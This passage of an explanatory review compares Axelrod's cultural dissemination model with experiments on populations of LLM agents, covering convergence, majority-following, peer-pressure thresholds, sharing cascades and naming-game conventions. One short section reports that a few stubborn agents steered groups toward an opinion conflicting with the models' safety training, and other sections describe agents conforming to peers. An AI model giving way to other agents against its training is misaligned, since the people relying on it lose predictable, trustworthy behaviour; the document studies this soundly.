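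The results also show that the populations were still far from a stable state. In S-Researcher's runs, average similarity rose from about 0.20 to 0.24. This average must cover all pairs of agents, because half of the neighbouring pairs had a similarity of at least 0.6, which would put the average for neighbours at 0.3 or more. The rise of 0.04 supplied about 1,000 of the 19,800 missing agreements, or 5 percent of those needed for a single culture. In *YuLan-OneSim*, neighbours were still becoming more alike after round 60, which can't happen once a grid has frozen.

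The number of regions in *YuLan-OneSim* levelled off, but that doesn't show that the run had reached its final state. Vazquez shows in *Divergent Time Scale in Axelrod Model Dynamics* that a population just below the threshold between consensus and fragmentation can approach its final state extremely slowly. The grids have five features with five traits each, well below the threshold of about 25 to 28 traits, so this slowdown should be milder. But Axelrod's sample run with ten traits still had dozens of regions after 40,000 events and ended with three.

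### Are the models reluctant to change?

Language models may also be less likely than Axelrod's agents to copy when they have the chance. If each copy adds one agreement on average for them too, S-Researcher's agents made about 1,000 copies in 100 rounds, or ten each. With one chance per agent per round, they would have copied about 10 percent of the time, half the initial rate under Axelrod's rule.

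*Decoupling Openness and Connectivity* (2025), an anonymous conference submission, varied this willingness on a similar grid with ten traits per feature. Instructions described some agents as conservative and uncomfortable with change, and others as moderately or highly open. The study measured the share of agents with the most common trait, averaged over the five features. After 50 steps with four neighbours per agent, this share was 28 percent for conservative agents, 37 percent for moderately open ones and 44 percent for highly open ones.

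The wording of a personality can thus change how far a population converges, but the exact figures may be unreliable. The submission reports that the share rose by only about one percentage point among conservative agents, so it must have started near 27 percent. A random start with 100 agents and ten traits should instead give about 15 percent.

A general reluctance to copy would not by itself preserve diversity. If agents refused to copy half the time, regardless of whom they would be copying, the population would take twice as long to reach the same final state. Reluctance changes the final state only if it depends on similarity or on the trait being copied, or if some agents never change.

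### Was the rule already in the design?

Wang and colleagues' design gives more similar neighbours a higher chance of interacting, although they write that the dynamics "emerge from language model reasoning rather than hard-coded behavioral rules". The scenario in *YuLan-OneSim* also specifies that more similar agents are more likely to interact. *Decoupling Openness and Connectivity* tells agents in the prompt that they are in a simulation based on Axelrod's model, and instructs conservative agents to adopt traits only from very similar ones. None of these experiments can show whether language models would favour similar agents on their own.

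This does not explain the extra cultures, because Axelrod's original rule also favours similar neighbours and still leaves only one culture. To produce more, the agents would have to apply the rule more strictly. With five features and five possible traits for each, 33 percent of neighbouring pairs start with nothing in common and another 41 percent share one feature. If language models needed more than one common feature to interact, 74 percent of pairs would be unable to interact at first, instead of 33 percent, and many more borders could freeze.

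The three explanations predict different things in the records:

| Explanation | How often agents copy | What happens in a longer run |
|---|---|---|
| The run stopped too soon | As often as under Axelrod's rule | Cultures merge until about one is left |
| Agents are reluctant in general | Less often, by the same factor at every level of similarity | The same, but later |
| Agents need more in common | Hardly ever below some level of similarity | Borders freeze between neighbours that still share a trait |

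To tell them apart, a researcher would first need to run the original rule on the same starting grids, for as many chances as the language models had. Neither study reports this control, though it would take very little effort because Axelrod's program, *Full Cultural Model*, is public. If the rule also left 35 to 65 cultures at that point, the reruns would give no evidence that language models behave differently from Axelrod's agents. If it left only a few, the researcher would next compare how often agents copied at each level of similarity.

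The start of a run can be compared with Axelrod's rule without a simulation. Under that rule, 100 chances to change produce about 20 copies early on. The grid has 180 neighbouring pairs, which gives 900 possible agreements between neighbours. Each early copy adds one agreement on average, so the similarity of neighbours should rise by about 0.022 per 100 chances. A much slower rise in the first few rounds would suggest that the agents are reluctant to change.

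In a second control, the researcher would pair agents at random, without telling them to prefer similar partners, and record which traits they copied. A link between similarity and copying could be attributed to the language models only if it appeared in this control, where the design does not favour similarity.

### When someone else chooses the contacts

Many LLM agents have no say in whose output they read. In *Cultural evolution in populations of Large Language Models* (2024), the experimenter places agents on a network, and each agent's prompt contains all the stories its neighbours have just written, whether or not they resemble its own. The same happens when a designer sends one agent's report to another. In these cases, similarity can affect whether an agent is persuaded by what it reads, but not whose output it reads.

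If it has no effect on persuasion either, a new trait spreads much more easily. Suppose an agent always copies one differing feature from the neighbour it picks, even if the two have nothing in common. The chance that an innovator's neighbour copies the innovation is then 1/(F − m), where m is the number of other features they share. Averaging over m in a random population gives a starting rate of

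v = (1 − q^(−F)) / (F(1 − 1/q)).

With five features and ten traits per feature, the starting rate v is 0.022 under Axelrod's rule and 0.222 when similarity has no effect. Without that effect, 59 percent of early adoption comes from neighbours who share nothing with the innovator and could not adopt under Axelrod's rule. In general, removing the effect of similarity multiplies the starting rate by about q, the number of traits per feature.

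The final outcome also changes. Because no border can freeze, the innovation eventually reaches everyone in a finite, connected population, however large q is. Lasting diversity must come from something else, such as random changes, agents that never change, or a preference for particular traits. The full agreement in Saab and Abdallah's groups is consistent with this, since nothing restricted influence to similar agents, but the task of matching a partner also gave the agents a reason to agree.

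A feed can restore or weaken the effect of similarity. If it ranks posts by how closely they match an agent's own, similar agents will see more of each other even if similarity has no effect on the language model itself. A list of trending posts weakens the effect, because it shows the same posts to agents with little in common. Chirper's agents can use both keyword search and a list of trending posts. Homophily on such a platform therefore depends partly on its software, and a change to the feed could open borders between dissimilar groups without any change to the agents.

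Some simulations suggest that similarity matters more than who is linked to whom. *Homophily dynamics outweigh network topology in an extended Axelrod's Cultural Dissemination Model* (2021) took agents' attitudes from survey data and found that the shape of the network made almost no difference in the long run. This result applies to populations of limited size with more features than traits. Near the original model's threshold, the network can still affect whether the population reaches consensus or fragments.

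### Could a shared base model act as a barrier?

Similarity may still matter among LLM agents whose contacts are assigned, but at the level of the base model. Agents on the same model tend to write alike, so they may adopt each other's terms and formats more easily, while agents on different models might read each other's text without changing their own behaviour. A similar barrier is known in training, where some traits pass from one model to another only if both have the same base model.

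In Axelrod's terms, the base model would be a feature that agents cannot copy by reading, so borders could freeze only between agents on different models. If every agent can interact with every other, the number of cultures at the end can't exceed the number of base models. A thousand agents running on three models could keep at most three cultures, no matter how many features and traits they started with. Adding more agents on the same models would not help a designer preserve diversity.

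Similarity could also reduce influence. If a text is close to what an agent would have written anyway, it offers little new to copy, so agents on other models may be the main source of unfamiliar behaviour. Fadaei and colleagues note that Chirper used several model variants, but neither Chirper study compares influence between agents on the same model with influence between agents on different ones.

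An experiment could make this comparison by giving agents texts that contain the same new convention, some written by their own base model and some by another. If the agents adopted the convention equally often from both, a difference in base model would not be a barrier. If they favoured their own model's texts, the experimenter could label some texts with the wrong author to test whether the agents were responding to the text's style or to the author's name.

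## One neighbour at a time, or many at once?

In each event of Axelrod's model, an agent interacts with a single neighbour. If all its neighbours are equally similar to it, its chance of adopting a new trait is proportional to the share of neighbours that have the trait. An LLM agent, by contrast, often reads output from many peers in one prompt and can respond to the balance among them. Sociologists had already objected to the model on the grounds that people, too, can respond to several neighbours at once.

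### Outvoting the innovator

Flache and Macy (2008), in *Local Convergence and Global Diversity*, kept Axelrod's grid and his use of similarity, but let several neighbours influence an agent at once. Each event in their version has four steps:

1. Pick an agent at random.
2. Go through all its neighbours, and count each one as influential with a probability equal to its similarity to the agent.
3. Pick at random a feature on which the agent differs from at least one influential neighbour.
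4. Give the agent the most common trait among the influential neighbours on that feature. If the agent's present trait ties for first place, the agent keeps it. Chance decides any other tie.

Voting makes it harder for an innovation to spread, especially among agents that are otherwise identical. Suppose one such agent on a square lattice has an innovation. Each of its neighbours has three other neighbours, all identical to it and therefore always influential, so the innovator loses the vote by three to one. The starting rate falls to zero, compared with 0.8 under Axelrod's rule with five features. On a ring the vote is tied, and the old trait stays. Under Axelrod's rule, a single committed agent eventually converts the whole population, but with voting even a solid square of committed agents would convert no one, because no agent outside the square touches more than one of its members.

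An innovator does better in a random population with many possible traits per feature, because its neighbour's influential contacts seldom agree with one another. The innovation can then win a tie by chance.

Flache and Macy ran both rules with five features and fifteen traits per feature, on grids where an agent could have up to 84 neighbours. When one neighbour at a time influenced an agent, grids of 1,024 and 10,000 agents ended with practically one culture. When several did so at once, the largest culture covered 57 percent of a grid of 100 agents, 16 percent of one of 1,024 and 2.2 percent of one of 10,000. Larger populations were more diverse under this second rule, the reverse of the result that had surprised Axelrod.

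Borders between cultures also withstood random changes much better when several neighbours exerted influence at once. Flache and Macy added random changes to traits and, at the same rate, random errors in the selection of influential neighbours, so that agents with nothing in common sometimes affected each other. With one neighbour at a time and 10,000 agents, raising the error rate from 0.00001 to 0.0002 shrank the largest culture from 91 percent of the population to about four agents. With several neighbours, the largest culture stayed between 2 and 6 percent of the population at every rate from 0.00001 to 0.1. Running the larger grids ten times as long hardly changed the results.

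In Axelrod's model, occasional influence between agents with nothing in common lets traits spread across every border between cultures. When many neighbours influence an agent at once, traits usually don't spread this way, because an agent that picks up a trait from another culture soon switches back to match most of its neighbours. The only exception was the grid of 100 agents, where nearly all agents ended up in one culture once the error rate exceeded about 0.001.

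### Following the majority

Flache and Macy had to assume how people respond to several neighbours. A researcher can measure how a language model responds by sending it the same prompt many times. In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024) gave each agent a list of all the other agents and their opinions, and asked which opinion it wanted to support. The two opinions were arbitrary letters. The prompt didn't include the agent's own earlier choice or a request for agreement.

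For nine of the ten models they tested, the chance of choosing the first opinion followed the curve

P = ½ × (1 + tanh(βm)),

where m is the share of agents supporting the first opinion minus the share supporting the second. De Marzo and his co-authors call β the majority force. At β = 0 the agent tosses a coin, and the larger β is, the more reliably it joins the majority. The table compares two values of β with copying one peer at random.

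| Share of peers with the new trait | Copying a random peer | β = 1 | β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 17% | 1% |
| 30% | 30% | 31% | 8% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 70% | 69% | 92% |
| 90% | 90% | 83% | 99% |

At the midpoint, the curve has a slope of β and the straight line has a slope of 1. If β is below 1, agents join a small majority less often than its share of the group would predict, so it shrinks. If β is above 1, a small majority grows. In groups of 50, agents running on GPT-4 Turbo or Claude 3 Opus always reached full agreement within ten updates each, while those running on GPT-3.5 Turbo or Claude 3 Haiku never did.

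The force that unites a divided group also makes it harder for a new trait to spread. With β = 3 and one innovator among 50 agents, an agent that reads the list picks the new trait 0.32 percent of the time, compared with 0.25 percent when there is no innovator. The innovator therefore adds 0.07 percentage points, whereas it would add 2 points if agents copied a random peer.

For most models, β fell as the group grew, but larger groups need a higher β to reach full agreement. When a group of N agents nearly agrees, each agent deviates with a probability of about e^(−2β), so the expected number of deviating agents is about N × e^(−2β). This number is below 1 only if β exceeds half the natural logarithm of N, which is 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. Full agreement became practically impossible above about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo.

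These limits apply only to unanimity, and a group that exceeds its limit can still agree almost completely. A thousand agents with β = 2.5 would fail the test because about seven would dissent at any time. The limit also rose steeply with a model's general ability, and newer models have long since replaced all ten, so today's agents may be able to reach unanimity in much larger groups.

Group size has a different effect when agents meet in pairs and see only their own recent meetings. According to NERDS (2026), a research group at the IT University of Copenhagen, larger populations of this kind settled on one word more predictably, although the size at which the outcome became practically certain ranged from two agents to about ten thousand. These agents' prompts don't get longer as the population grows, whereas each agent in the majority-following experiment had to read a longer list when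 the group was larger.

Seeing many peers does not always produce an S-shaped response. The agents on the German wikis could see dozens of earlier usernames, yet they used "Scout" about as often as it appeared in recent ones, which gives the straight line expected from random copying. Agents have no need to agree on a username, whereas being asked which opinion to support may suggest to them that the majority matters. The straight line is also an average over many agents, so it could hide individuals that each switch sharply but at different thresholds.

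### Who the peers are

Banerjee and Moghaddas measured how many peers it takes to make an agent accept a claim, such as "Tomorrow it will be 22°C in Boston." The prompt stated that between 0 and 10 of the agent's ten peers had accepted the claim and that the others had not weighed in. The agent had to answer ADOPT or DECLINE. Banerjee and Moghaddas calculated the probability of adoption from a and d, the model's internal scores for the two answers:

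p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − d))).

The curves were S-shaped. This formula turns any steady rise in a − d into an S if the rise is large enough, so the shape alone is weak evidence of how a model weighs its peers. The threshold, the number of peers at which p passes one half, is more informative. With Qwen2.5-3B, a small open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download), the threshold for a plausible claim was 3 peers if the prompt called them professional meteorologists, and 9.4 if it called them people known for spreading rumours. With the somewhat larger Mistral 7B and no description of the peers, the threshold was 2.1 for a forecast of 22°C, 5.2 for 35°C and 9.9 for 45°C.

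The instructions had an even stronger effect. Agents described as sceptical or independent never adopted the claim, however many peers had, while credulous agents running on Qwen adopted it when only one peer had. The standard instructions described the agent as tending to accept a claim if enough trusted peers do, which is itself a threshold rule. The experiment shows that a model can carry out such a rule in a graded way, but it is weaker evidence that agents follow one unprompted.

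Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025), in *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure*, gave no such instruction but reminded each agent of its previous answer. They also found S-shaped responses. Gemini 1.5 Flash changed its answer only if more than 70 percent of its peers disagreed, while GPT-4o-mini changed when a minority did. A new behaviour could therefore spread among agents running one model but not among agents running another on the same network.

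### Two of ten and twenty of a hundred

None of these experiments shows whether an agent responds to the number of peers with a trait or to their share. Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, varied the two separately. They showed Mistral 7B one of four political posts, told it how many of the accounts it followed supported the post, and asked whether it would reshare the post. They ran each combination of post, number of sharers and number of contacts 200 times, with up to 155 contacts.

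When two of its ten contacts had shared a post, the agent shared it at most 1 percent of the time. When twenty of a hundred contacts had, it did so 20 to 94 percent of the time, depending on the post. The proportion of contacts is 20 percent in both cases, so an agent that responded only to the proportion would have shared the post equally often in both. The next table gives the point at which the agent becomes more likely than not to share. The last column is the product of the other two.

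| Contacts | Share that must have shared | Number that must have shared |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 28–34% | 6–7 |
| 50 | 18–29% | 9–15 |
| 152 | 8–12% | 12–18 |

An agent with more contacts needs a smaller fraction but a larger number of them to share a post before it does the same, so neither a fixed fraction nor a fixed number describes the response. Baumann and Starnini see this as agreeing with the weaker majority force in larger groups, but the agreement is partial. A weaker force does make agents more likely to side with a minority of 20 percent. However, the point at which they are equally likely to choose either letter stays at an even split in groups of any size, because the two letters are interchangeable, unlike sharing a post and ignoring it.

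The content of the post mattered most for agents with few contacts. When one of an agent's three contacts had shared the post, the agent passed on "Everybody should have the right to own a gun" 82 percent of the time, but "Migration must be stopped" 2 percent of the time. The same model with the same prompt thus produced something close to a simple contagion for the first post and a complex contagion for the second.

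### From single decisions to cascades

Baumann and Starnini then placed 1,000 agents on random networks and had some of them share a post at the start. Each agent decided again whenever more of its contacts had shared, and it could not undo a share. The smallest starting group that got at least half of the population to share ranged from about 16 agents to more than 200, and in one case 300 were not enough. A single innovator, as in Tilles and Fontanari's version of Axelrod's model, would normally have failed on all of these networks.

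We can predict such cascades from the measured response in three steps. Let f(m, k) be the chance that an agent with k contacts shares the post when it learns that m of them have shared it.

1. An agent that ends up with m sharing contacts has had m chances to share, one at each count from 1 to m. The chance that it has shared by then is F(m, k) = 1 − (1 − f(1, k)) × (1 − f(2, k)) × … × (1 − f(m, k)). If the chances at one, two and three sharers are 5, 20 and 50 percent, for instance, F is 1 − 0.95 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 62 percent.
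2. Let s be the chance that a given contact shares. That contact either shared at the start or had enough sharers among its own other contacts, each of which also shares with chance s. This gives an equation with s on both sides, and its smallest solution is where the cascade stops.
3. From s and F follows the share of all agents that end up sharing.

The predictions closely matched the simulations with live language models, except that two of the posts spread slightly earlier. Close agreement was to be expected, because a table of f(m, k) contains everything that could affect the agents' decisions. The agents had no memory and were given only the post, m and k.

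An averaged response fails because it gives an agent the same chance of sharing whether two of its ten contacts have shared or twenty of its hundred. Baumann and Starnini's clearest example is a network with hubs, where 71 percent of agents had three to five contacts and only 11 percent had ten or more. They averaged the response curves over all the numbers of contacts that occurred, counting each number once, so numbers of ten or more made up 94 percent of the average. For one post, the averaged chance of sharing passed one half when 20 percent of contacts had shared, although agents with three to five contacts needed 37 to 46 percent. The average therefore predicted that 10 agents or fewer could start a cascade across the network, but it took about 40 to 130, depending on the post.

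Counting each number of contacts once is a weak baseline, but weighting each number by how many agents had it still left an average error of 9 percentage points in the final size of the cascade, compared with 14 for the simple average. The simple average can also err in the other direction. On the sparsest network, it underestimated how readily agents with few contacts shared the gun post, and failed to predict a cascade that reached about 73 percent of the population.

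A response curve measured in one large group made even worse predictions in almost every case. It predicted that 5 agents in 1,000 would start a spread in every network if agents responded to the proportion of sharers, but hardly any spread if they responded to the number of sharers. The majority force measured in a group of 50 may therefore be of little use for agents that read three colleagues each. When all agents have the same number of contacts, one curve is enough, provided the researcher measures it at that number.

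### Clusters or long-range links

In Axelrod's model, links to random distant agents help an innovation spread. They carry it past frozen borders and let it grow faster than on a ring, where adopters soon surround the innovator. Sociologists have argued the opposite for complex contagion, because a long-range link gives a distant agent only one exposure, which may not be enough, while in a cluster several adopters reach the same agent.

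Suppose each of 1,000 agents has six contacts and adopts a behaviour as soon as two of them have it. If the agents form a ring and each is linked to the three on either side, three adopters in a row are enough to spread the behaviour all the way round, because the next agent has three adopters among its contacts and the one after that has two. If the links are random and three agents start with the behaviour, the chance that any two of an agent's contacts are both adopters is about 0.003 × 0.002. Six contacts make 15 pairs, so the expected number of agents with at least two adopters among their contacts is about 1,000 × 15 × 0.003 × 0.002, or 0.09, and in roughly nine cases out of ten the behaviour spreads no further.

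Whether clustering helps depends on how much a second adopting contact raises an agent's chance of adopting. Let p(1) and p(2) be the chances of adopting with one and two adopting contacts. Two exposures yield p(2) adopters on average if they go to the same agent, and 2 × p(1) if they go to different agents. Clusters concentrate exposures on the same agents and long-range links spread them out, so clustering can help only if p(2) is more than twice p(1). In Axelrod's model the response curve is a straight line and p(2) equals 2 × p(1), so clustering gains nothing and wastes exposures on agents that have already adopted.

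Banerjee and Moghaddas tested this with 30 agents that had six contacts each on average. About 12 percent believed the claim at the start, and adoption was permanent. After 15 steps, an average of 67 percent believed it on a clustered ring and 43 percent on a random network. The figures were 83 and 65 percent with Mistral 7B, and 62 and 48 percent for a claim about traffic. More agents believed the claim on the ring in all three comparisons, which agrees with the S-shaped response.

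Three features of the design limit how far the result extends:

- On a ring of 30 agents with six contacts each, nobody is more than five steps from anybody else. With 1,000 agents the distance can be 167 steps, and the shortcuts in a random network would matter far more.
- Undecided agents got a new chance at every step. An agent with a 5 percent chance per step adopts within 15 steps 54 percent of the time, so even a weak response to a single adopter adds up. In a longer run, the random network might have caught up.
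- The simulation converted the share of believing neighbours into a number out of ten. On the random network, agents had different numbers of neighbours, and Baumann and Starnini's results suggest that this conversion can distort the response.

Banerjee and Moghaddas also chose a borderline plausible claim, for which the outcome was uncertain. They cite Wan, Riedl and Lazer (2025), who found that clustering helps when adoption is very rare without reinforcement and very likely with it. By that standard, clustering should help the post about stopping migration and hinder the one about guns. Baumann and Starnini's networks had hardly any clusters, so their simulations don't show whether it does.

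Agents that meet in pairs but remember earlier meetings fall between the two cases. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, simulated up to 100,000 such agents using response tables extracted from four language models. Each agent chose between two words based on its last five meetings. For three of the four models, agents reached agreement fastest when any agent could meet any other. They were slowest when each had only four fixed contacts, taking up to twelve times as long.

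Passaro and colleagues tested whether fixed contacts caused the delay by redrawing all links before every meeting while keeping each agent's number of contacts the same. On a network with hubs, this shortened the time to agreement by 14 percent in the median case and by 45 percent in the ten slowest cases. Fixed contacts let neighbours settle on a local word that conflicts with the rest of the population.

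But with one model and one pair of words, the population never agreed when any agent could meet any other, and always agreed when each agent had four fixed contacts. It also never agreed when the links kept changing. So repeated contact with the same few agents can be necessary for agreement, even if it usually delays it. The networks were random, so the study tests the effect of lasting contacts but not of clustering.

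### An experiment to separate the two accounts

No study has yet varied both how many peers an agent reads at a time and how clustered the network is. An experiment that did could run as follows:

1. Give each of 1,000 agents exactly six contacts. In half of the runs, arrange them in a clustered ring. In the other half, swap the ends of links at random, so that the clusters disappear but everybody keeps six contacts.
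2. Let the agents use an arbitrary label, and commit three linked agents to a new one.
3. In half of the runs on each network, show an agent the latest message of one random contact at a time. In the others, show it the messages of all six together.
4. Before the runs, measure the response to zero up to six adopting contacts with the same prompts.
5. Plot adoption against the number of messages read, because an agent that sees six at once would otherwise seem to learn faster.

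| What agents read | Measured response | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| One contact at a time | Straight line | Faster spread on the random network |
| All six together | p(2) more than twice p(1) | Further spread on the ring, frequent failure on the random network |
| All six together | p(2) at most twice p(1) | Faster spread on the random network |

The last two rows matter most. If agents that read all six contacts still spread the label faster over random links, reading many peers at once would not by itself make Axelrod's rule a bad approximation. The runs must be long enough to show both how fast and how far the label spreads, since stopping early would favour the network where it spreads faster at first. If the measured chance of adopting the label with no adopting contacts is well above zero, the label will appear all over the network without any copying, and the comparison will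 reveal little about the effect of links.

### After the committed agents leave

Banerjee and Moghaddas also tested whether a consensus needs continued support. They raised the share of committed believers from zero to 40 percent in steps and then lowered it to zero again, while ordinary agents could both adopt and abandon the claim. Agents that already believed the claim received a separate prompt telling them how many of their peers still believed it. Once the population had reached consensus, it stayed there even after the last committed agent had gone. Less plausible claims needed a larger share of committed believers to become established, but they too persisted without any.

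*Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* (Dolan, 2026) describes a similar result from a follow-up study by De Marzo and others, who simulated groups of 50 agents with nine models. A few stubborn agents could turn a group towards an opinion that conflicted with the models' safety training, and the group kept that opinion after the stubborn agents were removed. The two studies used different prompts and models, which makes the effect more credible.

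In Axelrod's model, nothing can change once all agents are identical, whether or not the innovator stays, so persistence after full consensus does not count against the model. The accounts differ when random changes occur, or when the committed agents leave early. Suppose they leave when 60 percent of a population has the new trait and the agents agree on everything else. Under Axelrod's rule, neither trait has an advantage if every agent has the same number of neighbours. The new trait's average share across runs stays at 60 percent, so it takes over in 60 percent of runs and disappears in the others. If agents follow the majority with a force well above 1, it should take over in nearly all runs. Removing the committed agents at several levels of adoption would therefore be a better test than waiting for consensus.

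### Small models and one-word answers

The two cascade studies used open-weight models with 3 to 7 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading models of 2026. Their agents answered with a single word, had no memory, and learned only how many peers had adopted something, not what those peers had written. The agents were also given a reason to conform or to share. Baumann and Starnini's agents, for example, were told to maximise engagement. The exact thresholds are therefore unlikely to apply to agents that work on long tasks.

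Giving the agents memory would change both the numbers and the method of calculating them. The formula for F(m, k) multiplies the chances of declining, which works only if each decision is independent of the last. An agent that remembers declining a post twice may be more likely to decline it again, or may take the third sharer more seriously. Because its response would then depend on its history, a researcher would have to measure many more combinations.

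Some evidence suggests that opinions can still be predicted when agents exchange full messages. *Physics of Agents* (Zou, 2026) reports on more than 10,000 communities of agents that discussed mathematics questions and political statements and revised their opinions. A fitted model in which agents tend towards lower social pressure predicted individual opinions from the starting opinions alone, including on networks not used in the fitting. But on the mathematics questions, agents with the correct answer influenced the others most, an effect that a count of how many peers hold each view would miss.

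## Are all traits equally easy to copy?

Axelrod's model treats traits as bare labels, so swapping their numbers changes nothing, and agents copy them exactly.

LLM agents can depart from Axelrod's model in two ways. Bias means agents adopt some traits more readily than others, no matter who has them, as people do with Arabic numerals. Transformation means the copy differs from the original in a consistent direction, as when agents on the German wikis read "confirmed" and wrote "CONFIRMED". Transformation can produce new traits, whereas bias only changes how common existing ones are.

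Researchers who study cultural evolution disagree about what drives cultural change. According to *Cultural evolution in populations of Large Language Models*, a "Californian" school assumes that something like natural selection acts on cultural traits, while a "Parisian" school explains change mainly by the non-random ways people alter what they pass on.

### How agents settle on a name

The clearest evidence of bias comes from the naming game, in which two agents try to choose the same name without conferring. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, ran it with groups of 24 agents that shared a base model. Each meeting had three steps:

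1. The software picked two agents at random.
2. Each agent received the rules, a list of permitted names (single letters in random order) and a record of its last five meetings, with both partners' choices and the points.
3. Each agent chose a name. Both gained 100 points if the names matched and lost 50 if they did not.

The prompt did not mention a wider population, and agents were rewarded only for agreeing with their current partner. Even so, groups running on each of the four models settled on a single letter out of ten. With three of the models, this took no more than 15 rounds of play across the population. Groups of 200 agents also reached agreement.

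In games with only two names, an agent whose first meeting succeeded kept its name 99.4 percent of the time, and one whose first meeting failed switched 97.3 percent of the time. After a failure, both partners usually switch, which swaps their names and leaves each name as common as before. Which name wins therefore depends on how agents respond to longer histories.

### A preference that no single agent shows

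Some letters won much more often than others, whereas all would have won equally often if they were equally easy to adopt. The most frequent winners also differed between models. In one simple case, agents could choose from the whole alphabet and most picked A in their first meeting, so the population settled on A.

When agents could choose only Q or M, those on all four models showed no clear preference in their first meeting, yet the populations still favoured one letter. Flint Ashery and colleagues traced this to how agents respond to their memories. The table shows their measurements for Llama 3.1 70B. Each pair of letters gives the agent's own choice, then its partner's.

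| First two meetings | Chance of choosing M next | Same history with the letters swapped | Chance of choosing Q next |
|---|---|---|---|
| MQ, QM | 84.8% | QM, MQ | 45.1% |
| QQ, QM | 93.6% | MM, MQ | 84.1% |
| QM, MM | 100.0% | MQ, QQ | 99.6% |
| MM, MM | 99.9% | QQ, QQ | 98.9% |

If the letters were interchangeable, the two percentages in each row would be equal. Averaged over these eight histories, agents choose M 56.3 percent of the time in their third meeting. More than three quarters of the 6.3-point excess over 50 percent comes from the first row, in which both earlier meetings failed. M then becomes more common, so agents encounter it and succeed with it more often.

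The evidence that single agents have no bias does not rule out a small one. Agents on Llama 3.1 chose M in 50.8 percent of 10,000 first meetings, which is compatible with a true rate of almost 52 percent. In the classical naming game, a small initial preference can decide the outcome. But a small bias would not explain why agents respond so differently to the two histories in the first row.

Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) found stronger evidence that interaction does more than amplify a hidden preference, in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*. An agent that chooses between two names and remembers up to five meetings has 1,365 possible memories. They gave each memory to four models, recorded the probability of each name, and used these probabilities to simulate populations of any size.

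Across eleven pairs of words, interaction sometimes strengthened the agents' initial preference, sometimes reversed it and sometimes created a preference where there had been none. For instance, single agents on Llama 3.1 preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more leaned towards "gay". Agents on all four models started with nearly the same preference between "her" and "his", yet populations on Qwen and Phi settled on "her", while those on GPT-4o and Llama settled on "his".

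Larger groups can be much more predictable in which word they settle on. When GPT-4o agents chose between "African" and "White", "African" won 60 percent of the time in groups of three, 72 percent in groups of ten, 98 percent in groups of 100 and practically always in groups of 1,000. Under Axelrod's rule, two equally common traits would be equally likely to win in a group of any size.

### How many committed agents it takes

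In the consensus regime of Axelrod's model, one committed innovator eventually converts everybody. In the naming game, this usually takes more than one committed agent. Flint Ashery and colleagues gave every agent a memory containing only successes with one name, then added agents committed to the other name. The share needed to overturn the convention ranged from 2 percent with Llama 3 (1 agent out of 48) to 67 percent with Llama 2 (16 out of 24). In experiments with people, it was about 25 percent.

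The favoured name was harder to displace than the less favoured one, which populations of Llama 3.1 agents abandoned even without any committed agents. For most models, the committed agents had only 30 rounds to displace a name, so smaller groups of them might have succeeded in longer runs.

Passaro and colleagues repeated this test on networks of 10,000 agents, using the response tables for the eleven word pairs. The share of committed agents needed depended heavily on their position in the network. On a network with hubs, the median share was 2.6 percent when they held the best-connected positions, 16 percent when they were placed at random and 35 percent when they had the fewest links. Starting at the hubs never needed a larger share than the other placements in any condition. On a network where most agents had four or five contacts, the shares were much closer together, at 6.4 percent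 for the best-connected positions and 15.4 percent for the least connected.

The next table shows the median share of randomly placed committed agents needed to overturn a convention, both in a network where every agent has four random contacts and in a population where anyone can meet anyone.

| Base model | Favoured word, four contacts | Favoured word, anyone | Other word, four contacts | Other word, anyone |
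|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 12.8% | 28.8% | 10.2% | 26.2% |
| GPT-4o | 12.2% | 16.6% | 5.1% | 10.2% |
| QwQ-32B | 42.2% | 43.5% | 7.0% | 23.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 30.7% | 23.7% | 0.3% | 0.2% |

For three of the four models, a test in which every agent can meet every other would overstate how robust a convention is on a sparse network, while for Llama the test would slightly understate it. The difference between the two words is often larger than the effect of the network, so a researcher who knows only the network can't predict how many committed agents an innovation needs.

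The network also occasionally changes which word wins, so the outcome doesn't always depend only on the words and the model. In 40 of the 42 combinations of model and word pair that always reached agreement, the same word won most runs on every network. Both exceptions involved GPT-4o. When any of 10,000 agents could meet any other, "she" always beat "he", but when each agent had four contacts, "he" won 95 percent of runs.

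### Drift towards agreement

Bias also appears when agents argue instead of matching names. In *Network Effects and Agreement Drift in LLM Debates*, Cau, Failla and Rossetti (2026) had 100 agents debate whether the ship of Theseus is still the same ship after its crew has replaced every part. Opinions ran from 0 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree). In each debate, one agent tried to persuade another. The second agent could accept the argument and move one point closer to the first agent's opinion, reject it and move one point away, or ignore it.

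When half of the agents began on each side, nearly all populations moved to the agreeing side, typically within 20 to 40 rounds. The exception was a network with almost no links between the two camps, where both survived. If 70 percent strongly agreed at the start, agreement took over whenever the camps had enough contact. If 70 percent strongly disagreed, disagreement stayed dominant but did not become unanimous. In Axelrod's model, swapping the camps' opinions would swap the results.

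When agents with opposing views debate, they are more likely to shift towards endorsing the statement under debate than towards rejecting it. Cau and colleagues call this agreement drift. They distinguish it from sycophancy, because an agent that gave in to its partner would shift in either direction. The drift was stronger with Gemma 3 than with Llama 3.1.

But they used only one statement, so agents may have been drawn to the idea that the ship remains the same rather than to agreement itself. Having agents debate the opposite statement would distinguish between the two explanations. *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics* (2026) uses statements worded in both directions so that an agent that agrees with everything gets a neutral score.

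Agents with a bias of this kind can still appear to reach consensus normally. In the DeGroot model, agents repeatedly average their contacts' opinions, and the final opinion is an average of the initial ones, weighted by each agent's position in the network. Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues (2026), in *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models*, found that LLM agents usually reached consensus and that their disagreement shrank exponentially, but the opinion they settled on differed from the DeGroot prediction.

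### A small bias produces an S-curve

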